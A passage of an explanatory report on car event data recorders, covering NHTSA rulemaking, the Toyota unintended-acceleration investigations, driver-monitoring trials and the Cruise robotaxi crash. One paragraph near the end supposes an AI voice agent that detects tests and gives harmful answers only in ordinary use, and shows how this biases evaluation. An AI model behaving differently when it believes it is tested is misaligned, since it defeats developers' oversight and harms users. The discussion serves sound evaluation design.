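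NHTSA estimated that the upgrade would cost $0.87 per vehicle where new software was enough and $2.20 where the hardware also had to change. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation estimated $5.40 per vehicle, plus $8.4 million per manufacturer for development and testing. It also pointed out that NHTSA's figures for the capacitors were off by a factor of about 1,000. NHTSA admitted that it had confused microfarads with millifarads, but found that the correct capacitors still added only two cents.

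Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay. It argued that more than 99 per cent of vehicles already had EDRs, and that the change needed only a little memory and minimal new software. It also pointed out that full compliance would come more than a decade after the deadline in the FAST Act. That law gave NHTSA two years to issue a rule after reporting to Congress, and NHTSA submitted its report in September 2018.

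Both sides may be right on the technical question, but about different cars. NHTSA found that some recorders in production needed only new software, but said it could not estimate how many cars had them.

A group from the IEEE objected more broadly, calling the delay a "failure of regulatory duty" and asking NHTSA to keep the 2027 date and adopt IEEE 1616.1. The group argued that 60 other countries had already implemented the necessary technical solutions, and that the United States needed a DSSAD to distinguish human from machine driving. This was a good argument for a second recorder but a weaker one against the phase-in, which concerned how many seconds the event data recorder keeps. NHTSA said adopting the standard would need a separate rulemaking.

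NHTSA seems to have given great weight to the possibility that manufacturers would disable their EDRs rather than redesign them in time. In 2024 the agency had written that it did "not share that concern". By 2026 it was citing the same risk as a reason for delay, because a car without a working EDR would provide no crash data for as long as it stayed on the road. Manufacturers could use this argument only because EDRs are voluntary. Fiat Chrysler said that removing them would go against its own safety goals, so it is uncertain how many companies would have done it.

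NHTSA expects the delay to save industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million by 2030. It could not estimate how many deaths or injuries the better data would prevent, so nobody can say whether the saving justifies the delay. Manufacturers will have to report each year how many of their vehicles comply, but NHTSA has not committed to publishing the totals.

### Who owns the data

The Driver Privacy Act of 2015, part of the FAST Act, makes the data in an EDR the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Other people may retrieve the data only under exceptions that include the owner's consent, a court or administrative order, and traffic safety research that does not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number.

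NHTSA maintains that the longer record raises no new privacy concerns, because EDRs store no personally identifiable data and overwrite everything except specified crash events. That is true of the device on its own, but Part 563 requires the owner's manual to warn that police could combine EDR data with the identifying details they collect in a crash investigation. SAE objected that a 20-second record would include behaviour unrelated to the crash, which could intrude on privacy and mislead investigators who lacked evidence from the scene. The IEEE group was more worried about tampering. It warned that outsiders could use the car's diagnostic port to copy or delete data, and proposed encrypted keys to prevent this.

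Under the Act, the data belong to the car's owner, even if someone else was driving. If an employee crashes a company car, the company owns the data and may have its own reasons to blame the employee. An injured pedestrian has no property right in the data and would normally need the owner's consent or an order to use them in a claim. Even with either, the recorder may have no data on the collision, because the impact fell below the trigger threshold or because no airbag fired and a later event overwrote the record.

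## Toyota's unintended acceleration: recorder data used to find a cause

In 2010 NHTSA read the event data recorders of crashed Toyotas to investigate drivers' reports that the cars had accelerated by themselves. The data were good evidence that many of these drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, but weaker evidence about the throttle software, because the recorder got its pedal readings from other computers in the car.

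### Complaints and recalls

Toyota switched the Camry to an electronic throttle with the 2002 model. A sensor on the accelerator pedal signals the engine's computer, which opens the throttle with a motor. NHTSA investigated this system in 2004 and closed the case after about four months. According to NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011), the agency denied four more petitions about unintended acceleration between 2005 and 2009.

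On 28 August 2009 a Toyota-made Lexus ES350 crashed near San Diego, killing four people. A dealer had lent out the car with a floor mat designed for a Lexus SUV, and the fire after the crash fused the accelerator pedal to the mat. Three days earlier another customer had complained that the mat in the same car had trapped the pedal. Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles that October to replace or reshape the pedals, and another 1.1 million in January 2010. It also recalled 2.3 million vehicles, many of them also covered by the other recalls, because friction could make the pedal stick.

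By early March 2010 NHTSA had found 3,054 complaints of unintended acceleration in Toyotas, but most had arrived after the October recall, and many described old incidents. Publicity had changed how readily people complained, so nobody could tell from the totals whether the cars were failing more often. By the end of 2010 people had reported 75 fatal incidents with 93 deaths. NHTSA traced only one of these, the San Diego crash, to a cause in the vehicle. Of the 75 incidents, 22 involved cars without an electronic throttle.

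### Reading 58 crashed cars

NHTSA received its first tool for reading Toyota's recorders in early March 2010, while Toyota was giving mixed accounts of what the recorders could do. In February, *Toyota Woes Put Focus on Black Box* (Searcey and Linebaugh, 2010) reported the company's view that the recorder might not help reconstruct accidents. By July, Toyota was citing recorder data as "very clear evidence" that some drivers had pressed the wrong pedal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota appears to do an about-face on reliability of black boxes*. The company also admitted that a bug in the reading software could give wrong speeds. According to the law blog Legal Examiner, Toyota said it had fixed the bug in June and that the bug had not affected the pedal and brake readings.

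NHTSA therefore tested the recorders itself. Its engineers drove three Toyotas into the back of a moving pickup, going 2 to 5 mph faster than the pickup, and compared the stored data with separate instruments that took 200 readings a second. All of the roughly 200 data points agreed within the tolerances, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorder* (2011). Every system in the three cars was working, so the test showed that the recorders are accurate in cars without faults.

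Between March and August 2010, investigators inspected 58 vehicles after crashes allegedly involving unintended acceleration. They learned of about half the crashes from complaints to NHTSA, and of the rest from police, insurers, the media and Toyota. They selected only vehicles that had a recorder that could store pre-crash data, the owner's consent, and a location and condition that allowed them to retrieve the data. They also examined the crash scenes and interviewed the people involved.

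| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| No unintended acceleration, on closer examination | 12 |
| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Driver probably pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |

According to the recorders, 29 of the 39 drivers in the last group never touched the brake, and six braked only in the last second or at impact. The accelerator reading was steady or rising in 35 cases. Most of the incidents began at 15 mph or less, typically in a car park or driveway, and 24 of the drivers were 65 or older.

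One of the inspected cars, a 2007 Camry, hit a building as its driver turned into a parking space. NHTSA (2011) published the trace:

| Seconds before trigger | 4.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 9.9 |
| Accelerator | Off | Off | Off | Off | Full | Full |
| Brake | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| Engine speed (rpm) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 2,400 |

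The driver appears to have pressed the accelerator while meaning to brake. However, the engine speed rises one reading before the accelerator does, as if the engine had raced before anyone touched the pedal. A delay in the data can explain this, since the car's network refreshes the accelerator value only about every half second and the "off" at 1.2 seconds may have been out of date. The recorder samples once a second, so a lurch this short leaves only two or three useful readings. The same limitation matters for incidents like the one in Safety Research & Strategies' *Unfortunate Chapter Continues*, in which a 2010 Corolla surged into a parked Jeep. The Corolla's driver said her foot was on the brake at the time.

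Similar recorder data sometimes had different explanations. In the floor-mat case, the recorder showed a high, unchanging accelerator voltage with the brake on throughout. Physical evidence that the mat had held the pedal down settled that case. In a 2010 Camry that struck a kerb, the recorder also showed full accelerator with the brake on, but the voltage varied, and NHTSA concluded that the driver was pressing both pedals.

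The 58 vehicles were not a random sample, so the share of wrong-pedal cases among them is weak evidence of the share among complaints in general. NHTSA did not think pedal error explained the rare, prolonged incidents at high speed, which it attributed mostly to floor mats. The recorder data made a widespread electronic fault unlikely but could not exclude a rare one. Even if the 40 confirmed incidents had been a random sample, finding no electronic fault among them would be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with such a fault in up to about 7 per cent of all incidents.

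### NASA's search for a fault

NHTSA asked NASA to look for faults in the throttle electronics that could plausibly occur on the road. NASA's resulting report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), focused on the 2005 four-cylinder Camry. NHTSA's report reproduces the findings.

NASA found that two electrical faults in the pedal sensor could together produce a signal like that of a driver pressing the accelerator. Both had to fall within a precise range of resistance and occur in the right order, or the computer would detect a fault and record it as a trouble code. In one failed pedal, NASA found a tin whisker, a tiny metal filament that had grown between two contacts and caused one such fault. Releasing the pedal still closed the throttle, and the brakes still worked.

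NHTSA argued that if undetected pairs of faults were happening on the road, the much larger number of near misses would have left trouble codes. Warranty records showed no such trend, and neither did data from 188 newer Camrys in reported incidents. This is a strong argument against faults in the pedal sensor, but not against a software failure that also stops the computer from storing codes.

NASA also analysed the software and found no defect that would cause unintended acceleration by itself, "with the tools utilized during the course of this study". IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* quotes Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, making the less careful claim that there was no electronic cause for high-speed acceleration in Toyotas, "Period." But NASA had noted that neither the car nor any diagnostic tool could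 capture the state of the software before an incident. Evidence of a temporary software failure might therefore have been lost before investigators arrived.

The two halves of the investigation also relied largely on different cars. NHTSA's recorder tests used models from 2007 onwards, because their recorders stored pre-crash data, whereas NASA did most of its engineering analysis on the 2005 Camry. The wrong-pedal findings were therefore not a direct check on the software that NASA had examined most closely.

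### Bookout v. Toyota

In September 2007, 76-year-old Jean Bookout left an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the exit ramp and crashed into an embankment. She was badly injured, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The case went to trial in October 2013 and was the first to test the claim that Toyota's electronic throttle was to blame, according to Claims Journal (2013). Toyota's lawyer told the jury that the car had no defect that would have caused the crash and that Bookout had made a mistake.

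Recorder data could not settle the argument. Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), a repost of a trade-press article, says the car had no black box to record the driver's actions. A contributor to a safety-engineering mailing list wrote in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota* that the car probably did have a recorder, but that the suspect software wrote its data. Neither side is known to have shown the jury a recording of pedal use. The experts argued instead about the engine software and its trouble codes.

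Michael Barr, a software engineer working for the plaintiffs, had spent about 18 months studying Toyota's code. His trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, describe Task X, one of 24 programs meant to run continuously in the engine's computer. Task X calculated how far to open the throttle and stored the result in memory, and a separate program read that value and drove the motor. If an error in memory stopped Task X, the motor program could keep using the last value, whatever the driver did with the accelerator. The slides do not mention the event data recorder.

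Barr argued that Toyota's several safeguards against such failures shared a weakness. Task X contained the five fail-safe modes and most of the software needed to store trouble codes. A watchdog, a timer that should restart the computer when a program stops, could not detect the loss of Task X. A separate monitoring chip could intervene, but if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, it did so only after the driver fully released the brake. In one vehicle test, the car sped up from 68 mph to more than 90 after Task X stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds.

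The test is good evidence that stopping Task X could be dangerous, but not that Task X stopped in Bookout's car. Barr conceded that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty. He said the design "deletes" evidence, because the engine works normally after a restart and the computer has stored no error. He still considered a Task X failure more likely than not, citing the lack of a mechanical fault, witness testimony that the driver was braking, and the distance the car travelled.

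Barr also disputed what Toyota had told NASA. Toyota had said that the processor's memory could detect and correct errors, but Barr found that this was untrue of the 2005 Camry. Toyota had also said that 41 per cent of one critical area of memory was in use, whereas Barr put the figure at 94 per cent. If he was right, the design NASA cleared was safer than the one in the car.

A Toyota witness replied in a deposition that all software has bugs, so the question was whether a bug mattered. A 2016 critique in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine later found that the trial evidence did not support Barr's conclusion about Task X. Its author's company had begun working for carmakers by then, but the critique is right that showing a failure could happen is different from showing that it did.

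The jury may have relied more on skid marks than on the software analysis. Bookout had pulled the parking brake, and her rear tyres left marks of 150 feet and 25 feet. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm critical of Toyota, quotes the plaintiffs' lawyer saying the marks "showed that she was braking". They showed that she was trying to stop, but a driver pressing the wrong pedal might also pull the parking brake. A reliable record of the brake pedal would have been better evidence than either.

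The jury awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and Schwarz's family, and found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard". Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages. In a parallel federal case about another 2005 Camry, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*, Judge Selna (2013) let a design-defect claim proceed although no single expert had shown that an identified defect caused the crash. He held that the law did not require a plaintiff to identify a specific defect. A jury can therefore find against a manufacturer on circumstantial evidence, even when a record is missing.

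### When the suspect computer supplies the data

Toyota's recorder was only partly independent of the engine's computer. The airbag system's own sensors measured the force of a crash, but the speed, accelerator and brake readings came from other systems, as they generally do in EDRs. If one of those systems fails, the recorder can store a false value even when it is working correctly itself.

The table lists what this kind of recorder should show under competing explanations, assuming the driver is trying to brake. NHTSA found cases in which the driver pressed the wrong pedal and cases in which the pedal was trapped. The other patterns are deduced from how the data reach the recorder.

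| Cause | Accelerator reading | Brake reading | Further evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the wrong pedal | Rising or full | Off | Driver's account, scene |
| Mat traps the pedal | High and steady | On | Mat, pedal, overheated brakes |
| Throttle opens but pedal data are correct | Off | On | Throttle position |
| Pedal sensor sends a false signal | Pressed | On | Sensor, trouble codes |
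| Computer stops updating pedal data | Possibly the last value | Possibly the last value | A separate sensor or camera |

The brake reading is the best evidence against an electronic fault in NHTSA's cases. A faulty accelerator sensor or a stuck throttle would not keep a driver's braking out of the record unless the failure also stopped the brake signal. The accelerator reading in the parking-space Camry also changed from off to full during the recording, which is hard to reconcile with a computer that had stopped updating it.

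The case of a 2007 RAV4 that hit a wall is less clear. Its driver said that both pedals were down. The recorder stored two events nine seconds apart, and all 12 readings showed the brake off and the accelerator at exactly 3.71 volts. Holding the accelerator to the floor would produce these readings, but so might a value that had stopped updating. The pedal data also cannot explain why the car slowed from 53 to 44 mph before the first trigger, though contact with something at the roadside might.

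A recorder could address this problem by taking the brake signal directly from the switch, storing the throttle's actual position as well as the pedal's, and noting when each value last changed. It could also log whether the engine computer's programs were still running. Recording the same readings for longer would not solve the problem. Cabin video like Uber's would provide a check independent of the suspect computer.

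### What the recorders changed

Recorder data played little part in the recalls, because Toyota had announced them before NHTSA had a tool to read the company's recorders. The recalls were prompted by a melted floor mat, an earlier customer's complaint and Toyota's field reports of sticking pedals. Recorder data later gave NHTSA a reason not to demand another recall, this time of the electronics. According to Edmunds' *NASA Says Vehicle Electronic Throttles Safe*, the National Research Council found in 2012 that the decision to close the investigation was justified, but it was troubled that NHTSA could not answer public concerns about the technology.

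Brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses both pedals, was also adopted mainly because of evidence other than recorder data. NHTSA pressed Toyota to add it during the floor-mat recall, and the company did so for recalled models with keyless ignition. NHTSA later proposed a standard for all manufacturers. The system helps when a mat traps the accelerator, and it could also help in some electronic failures, provided it did not run inside the program that had failed. It would not have helped the 29 drivers who, according to recorder data, never touched the brake. The relevant response for them was the research into pedal placement that NHTSA promised in 2011.

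NHTSA also said it would consider new rules on recorders, but it never carried out its plan to make them compulsory. Toyota's recorders still improved. *Accuracy of Recorded Driver Inputs in Toyota Part 563 EDR* (2014) tested 2013 models whose recorders sampled faster and stored more kinds of data. The federal format rule, which predates the scandal, probably contributed more to this than the scandal did.

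In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a US criminal charge of wire fraud. The charge concerned misleading statements about trapped and sticking pedals, not a defect in the throttle software. Prosecutors had to establish what the company knew and what it told the public, which a car's event data recorder could not show.

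## Trials of whether being recorded changes behaviour

A recorder could prevent harm even if nobody ever read its data, simply by making people who know it is there take more care. Trials with drivers give this idea only modest support. The strongest evidence is for recording combined with feedback, in which someone reviews the recordings and discusses them with the driver.

The effect of recording alone is hard to test because it requires a comparison group of unrecorded drivers, and researchers usually measure risky driving with the recorder itself. Crashes are the main exception, since employers and insurers count them even without recorders. But crashes are rare, so a trial that counts them needs many vehicles over a long period. Most researchers have instead recorded every driver and varied how the recordings were used.

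### Seven fleets in Belgium and the Netherlands

*Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) reports the best-known trial that did include unrecorded vehicles. The trial matched each of seven company fleets that had fitted recorders with at least one similar fleet that had not. Of the 840 vehicles, 270 had recorders. The vehicles had 1,836 accidents over about 3,100 vehicle-years, or roughly 0.6 per vehicle per year, so most were presumably minor. Accidents in the fleets with recorders fell by an estimated 20 per cent on average.

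That figure is very uncertain. SWOV, the Dutch road safety research institute that published the full report, says the trial had fewer vehicles than the researchers had calculated they would need. Several fleets showed a statistically significant reduction, but the effect varied with the type of transport and the fleet's earlier safety record. The first phase was part of a European Commission research programme, and the Association of Dutch Insurers and some of its members supported the second. Fleet owners volunteered and paid their own costs. A company that pays for recorders may well also be tightening its other safety rules, and matching fleets by vehicle and traffic type doesn't remove that difference.

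Two years after the full report, SWOV researchers Roszbach, Heidstra and Wouters (1999) wrote in *Datarecorders in voertuigen*, a study for the Dutch transport ministry, that the trial had raised more questions than it answered, at least to some extent. Wouters had also co-written the earlier study. The researchers had urged the companies to give drivers feedback, but did not know how much the companies gave. Accidents rose in some fleets, though not significantly. The effect might also have been temporary, either because drivers discovered that they did not need to change or because managers lost interest.

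The trial is better evidence of how a recorder affects driving within a system of supervision than of how it affects driving by itself. Most of the devices were accident recorders, which work much like the EDR in an ordinary car. But these drivers had an employer who could read the device, and they knew that the data could help decide who was responsible for a collision, according to Atchison (2018), in *Using Telematics in Professional Vehicle Fleets*. Roszbach and colleagues thought that drivers probably also heard about the recorders from one another, since it was otherwise hard to explain why the effect spread so quickly.

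Atchison, writing for the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, also cites a British study in which police vehicles with recorders had 20 to 25 per cent fewer collisions, and a Dutch police study with a 20 per cent reduction. The Dutch figure comes from a 1997 SWOV report, so it is probably from the Wouters and Bos trial rather than independent confirmation. Although the project's supporters included a telematics company, the review reached the fairly restrained conclusion that weak methods and a shortage of research had prevented a consensus on whether such systems work.

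### Recording with and without coaching

An in-vehicle monitoring system records everyday driving, so managers can discuss it with drivers before a crash happens. In *Effects of Behavior-Based Driver Feedback Systems on Commercial Long Haul Operator Safety*, Pradhan, Lin and colleagues based their study on an American trucking company's introduction of such a system. The system's cameras saved 12 seconds of video when a truck braked or swerved hard, or when it exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph for at least 20 seconds. The system recorded 114 drivers throughout the study, but managers saw none of the recordings and the drivers received no feedback. Another 116 drivers were recorded in the same way for four weeks, after which managers began to coach them and a light in the cab flashed whenever the camera triggered.

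| Group | Events per 1,000 miles, first 4 weeks | Events per 1,000 miles, later 30 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording only | 0.743 | 0.514 | −31% |
| Recording, then light and coaching | 0.919 | 0.276 | −70% |

The difference between the groups is large, but the company did not assign drivers at random, and the coached group's rate started higher, so it had more room to fall. The 31 per cent fall in the other group does not measure the effect of recording, because the cameras were already running in the first four weeks. That group's rate might have fallen because drivers were slowly adjusting to the camera, or because the season or the routes changed. Volvo Group Trucks funded the study and employed one of its authors.

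This fleet also had a check on its managers. Every week, the system's supplier sent the lead safety manager a report on events that nobody had yet discussed with a driver and on drivers who were still distracted. A similar report at Uber would have shown how seldom its managers watched their cabin video.

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) separated the effect of the warning light from that of the coaching. Most of the researchers worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a US government research agency, and the CDC Foundation supported the project as a partner. A commercial vendor supplied the equipment and scored the videos. The trial ran from 2012 to 2014 at 20 sites, in 315 vehicles that were either delivery trucks or pickups used by oil and gas technicians.

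Every vehicle had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. After a baseline period, one group of sites received the warning light alone, then the light with coaching. A second group received the same feedback in the opposite order, and a control group received no feedback. In a coaching session, a supervisor and a driver privately watched clips of the driver's mistakes. Then the lights and coaching stopped. The table shows the share of sampled clips that contained seriously risky driving, such as texting or a combination of lesser faults.

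| Period | Sites with feedback | Control sites |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.5% | 12.6% |
| Light only, before any coaching | 7.5% | 9.8% |
| Light and coaching | 6.0% | 9.8% |
| Light only, after coaching | 6.7% | 9.8% |
| After feedback ended | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The control figure of 9.8 per cent covers both middle periods together. Bell and colleagues compared the groups with odds ratios, where 1 would mean that risky driving had fallen equally in both groups. Coaching with the light had a ratio of 0.52 against the control group, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.33 to 0.82. It also did better than the light alone, with a ratio of 0.61. The light alone had a ratio of 0.86 against the control group, but its interval of 0.51 to 1.43 is compatible with a substantial benefit or some harm.

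The size of the coaching effect is less certain than its direction. In the raw counts, the odds of risky driving fell by about 46 per cent under coaching and by 24 per cent in the control group, which gives a ratio of about 0.72 rather than 0.52. Only the oil and gas company assigned its sites at random. The cameras' view was blocked in 16 per cent of the clips. The vendor, worried about liability, did not score collisions, so the trial cannot show whether coaching prevented crashes.

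Seat belts are the clearest case of recording without consequences. Both companies required belts, yet at baseline an unfastened belt appeared in 21 per cent of clips from the feedback sites and 31 per cent from the control sites. The share then rose to 40 per cent at the control sites, even though a camera pointed at the driver throughout, and fell to 14 per cent at the feedback sites during coaching. The rule and the camera had not been enough to make these drivers fasten their belts, but talking with a supervisor evidently persuaded some of them.

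The trial still did not compare recording with no recording. The control drivers saw a weekly graph of their whole site's safe mileage, so they had a little feedback. Every vehicle had also carried the equipment for at least ten weeks before the researchers began to collect their clips. If drivers were more careful when the cameras first arrived, the clips would not have shown it.

The reduction in serious risks lasted after the lights and coaching stopped, but the feedback sites no longer had a statistically significant advantage over the control sites in seat belt use. Atchison reports that drivers in the wider research adapt to feedback and incentives but do not keep up the change once these are withdrawn. NIOSH now describes monitoring as potentially effective when employers pair it with video-based coaching, which is about as strong a claim as the trial supports.

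### The carrier that barely coached

An earlier trial, run by Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of Virginia Tech at two trucking companies, complicates the case for coaching. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the US truck-safety agency, paid for the trial and published the results in *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010). Cameras recorded silently for four weeks. For the next 13 weeks, a light flashed when the camera triggered, and managers could watch the clips and coach the drivers. DriveCam, which sold the system, collected and scored the data.

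| | Carrier A (long-haul) | Carrier B (local) |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who completed the trial | 36 | 41 |
| Events per 10,000 miles, silent recording | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Events per 10,000 miles, light and coaching | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Reduction | 38% | 52% |
| Drivers surveyed who said a manager had shown them the video | 8 of 10 | 1 of 14 |

Carrier B had the larger reduction, although its managers hardly followed the coaching method. Drivers there rated the coaching sessions as moderately negative and said they were very unlikely to use what they heard. Managers usually gave feedback by messaging every driver, such as with a reminder to obey the company's seat-belt policy. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's report suggests that these reminders, together with drivers' knowledge that the company was monitoring them, were enough to change how they drove.

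That is possible, but the trial had no control group and a baseline of only four weeks, during which Carrier B's cameras captured just 65 events. The published p-values, 0.046 for Carrier A and 0.03 for Carrier B, come from one-sided tests. Two-sided tests, which allow for the possibility that monitoring makes driving worse, would roughly double both values and put them above the usual threshold of 0.05. Falls in the most serious events were not statistically significant at either company, even by the one-sided test.

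A comparison within Carrier A does not settle the question. Events fell by 42 per cent among the 13 drivers who had watched their own video with a manager, and by 34 per cent among the other 23. These reductions are similar, and with so few drivers the gap between them could easily be chance, although the report emphasises that only the first was statistically significant.

Drivers may respond to signs that somebody has looked, which would reconcile Carrier B's results with the seat-belt figures. Carrier B's messages were unhelpful as coaching, but they showed drivers that a manager was paying attention. The control drivers in the NIOSH trial saw only a graph for their whole site, so none of them had reason to think that a supervisor had seen them without a belt. No trial here isolated this factor, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, a company could get some of the benefit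 by reviewing a small sample of recordings, provided it regularly told drivers that it had done so.

### Young drivers

Private cars have no fleet manager to review recordings, so trials with young drivers have relied on other people. Parents took this role in a 2007 American study summarised by the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration. Cameras in newly licensed teenagers' cars saved 20 seconds of video after a hard manoeuvre, and each week the family reviewed the clips and a report card. Recorded events fell from 8.6 per 1,000 miles to 3.6 in the first nine weeks and 2.1 in the next nine. The 76 per cent reduction was statistically significant, but the summary mentions no comparison group, and new drivers generally improve with practice.

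SWOV's *Intelligent transport and advanced driver assistance systems (ITS and ADAS)* (2019) concludes that the effect of a recorder of everyday driving depends strongly on the consequences, which can be rewards as well as penalties. It cites research from 2005 that found no effect on young drivers who faced no consequences for what the recorder showed, and a 2017 study with feedback in which hazardous events fell by 50 per cent or more.

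Even when participants are promised no consequences, a trial may not measure the effect of recording alone. Roszbach and colleagues discuss a German and Austrian experiment with young drivers, often described as having no feedback. The experimenters knew that nobody would use the data against the participants, but the participants could not be sure. Some may have driven carefully until they realised that nothing would happen.

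Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024) ran the largest recent trial, *Driver2020*, for the UK Department for Transport, which also funded it. They randomly assigned newly qualified drivers aged 17 to 24 to different groups. Drivers in one group could choose whether to use a phone app that scored their driving and rewarded safe driving with small treats, such as coffee vouchers, and entry to a monthly draw for a month's free car insurance. The control group was offered nothing.

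A year later, the researchers compared collisions reported by 2,234 people who had been offered the app and 2,258 in the control group. They found no statistically significant difference, even after allowing for mileage, age, gender and the pandemic. Very few people had used the app, but the comparison included everyone who had been offered it and returned a survey, so even an app that worked very well for its users would have had little effect on the average.

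Weekley and colleagues also looked separately at people who had recorded at least one journey. In one survey, 669 of them described their driving as more inattentive, careless, irresponsible and risky than the control group described theirs. The app may have made them worse drivers or more honest about their faults. Later in the year they did slightly less of their driving in the dark, 36 per cent against 38 per cent.

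The trial is therefore good evidence about the policy of offering drivers a voluntary app with modest rewards, but poor evidence about how monitoring affects those who accept it. Evidence about the policy matters more to a government that hopes people will choose to be monitored. The drivers who most need feedback may also be the least likely to sign up for it.

### Why a crash-only recorder probably changes little

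According to SWOV, an EDR does not itself affect how people drive, unlike a recorder of everyday driving. It might have an effect if the data had legal consequences for drivers, but SWOV considers this unproven. In its view, EDRs improve safety indirectly, mainly through better knowledge of why crashes happen.

Nobody reads an EDR unless there has been a crash. Someone who speeds to work every day for ten years without hitting anything leaves no evidence, gets no feedback and faces no penalty. The recorder raises the expected penalty only for journeys that end in a crash, and drivers generally do not expect to crash. Anyone who did would already have a much stronger reason to slow down than the chance of an investigator reading the EDR.

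The Wouters and Bos fleets had accident recorders too, but a company has reasons to check the data that a private owner lacks. Roszbach and colleagues point out that a fleet manager may follow up an unexplained trigger, whereas private drivers usually know what caused it and would probably ignore it. In 1999 a specialist firm normally had to process the data, which was expensive for an individual. Roszbach and colleagues argue that recorders would influence private motorists only if the police, the courts or an insurer took over the fleet manager's role.

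They also warn that a threat loses its effect if nobody carries it out. Their example is the Dutch decision in 1988 to introduce separate motorway limits of 100 and 120 km/h with additional enforcement. The initial effect almost disappeared within a year, once drivers realised that enforcement was milder than they had feared. An EDR's deterrent effect seems especially likely to fade, because most owners will never see anybody read one, and many may not know their car has one.

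Cost used to be another objection. Roszbach and colleagues estimated that fitting every Dutch vehicle with a 1,000-guilder recorder would cost more than 600 million guilders a year over ten years. If the 20 per cent reduction in fleet accidents also applied to deaths among all motorists, which they doubted, the recorders would save nearly 200 lives a year, at roughly 3 million guilders per life. Recorders now come with the airbag controller and cost very little. The review is the expensive part, because somebody has to watch the clips and speak to the drivers. Managers in the two-carrier trial found coaching moderately time-consuming, although a session lasted only about ten minutes.

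### What good conduct on a recording can show

People who know what sets off a recorder can learn to avoid setting it off. The vendor in the NIOSH trial had noticed that drivers learn to "drive softer", as Bell and colleagues put it. A driver who brakes more gently but texts as often as before will trigger fewer clips, so fewer clips will show texting. For its commercial customers, the vendor periodically makes the cameras more sensitive to counter this.

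During the trial, the researchers kept the trigger at one sensitive setting, randomly chose one clip per vehicle per day, and measured the share of clips with risky driving rather than the number of clips. This partly avoids the problem, because gentler braking reduces the number of clips without necessarily changing what they contain. The two-carrier trial and the Volvo-funded study counted events per mile, so some of their reductions may reflect smoother driving by people who were still distracted. Smoother driving is probably safer in itself, but it is a smaller improvement than the percentages suggest.

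Drivers can also trigger a sensor without doing what it is meant to check. Bell and colleagues describe an earlier study of ambulance crews in which a device detected whether the seat belt was buckled. That study's researchers acknowledged that some drivers may have buckled the belt behind their backs, in which case the true rate of belt use was much lower than the recorded rate. A camera facing the driver would have shown this, but drivers can block or misalign cameras.

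People who can switch a recorder off can choose what reviewers see. If police officers tend to leave their body cameras off when they expect trouble, for example, the footage will make their conduct look better than it is, even if the cameras don't change their behaviour. Reviewers can partly correct for this by comparing the footage with dispatch records and investigating unexplained gaps.

The same reasoning applies to AI models tested before release, because a conversation may contain clues that it is a test. Suppose a voice agent gives a harmful answer in 1 of every 100 ordinary calls, but never in a call that it classifies as a test. If it correctly classifies 99 per cent of tests, 10,000 test calls will include only 100 that it treats as ordinary, and these will produce about one harmful answer. The developer would estimate the rate at 1 in 10,000, a hundred times too low. Running more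 tests of the same kind would reduce the random error in the estimate but would not correct this bias.

If a system can tell a test from ordinary use and behaves differently in the two, its good conduct in the test is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. Recordings of real calls avoid much of this problem because reviewers can examine ordinary use directly. They work best if every call is recorded and reviewers choose a random sample afterwards, so that nothing during a call indicates whether anybody will review it. The disadvantage is that reviewers can find a bad answer only after the caller has received it.

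## Cruise and Tesla: crashes in which the company held the record

An event data recorder stays in the wrecked car, where an investigator with a reading tool and legal access can copy its data. Cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance can record much more, including video and what the software detected, and may send that data to the manufacturer. After a Cruise robotaxi crash in San Francisco and a Tesla crash in Florida, each company held the fullest record of what its software had done, and outsiders had trouble getting a complete account.

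### The second movement

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM), and the Nissan's driver fled. The taxi ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her another 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine how Cruise had dealt with regulators, and Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to analyse the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services. The times below come from Exponent's analysis and are measured from the taxi's first contact with the woman.

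| Seconds | Event | Taxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | Nissan hits the woman in the next lane | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | Software begins to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | Front bumper hits her; software registers a side collision | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | Taxi stops for less than 0.1 seconds | 0 |
| 1.83 | Taxi starts to pull over, dragging her | Up to 7.7 mph |
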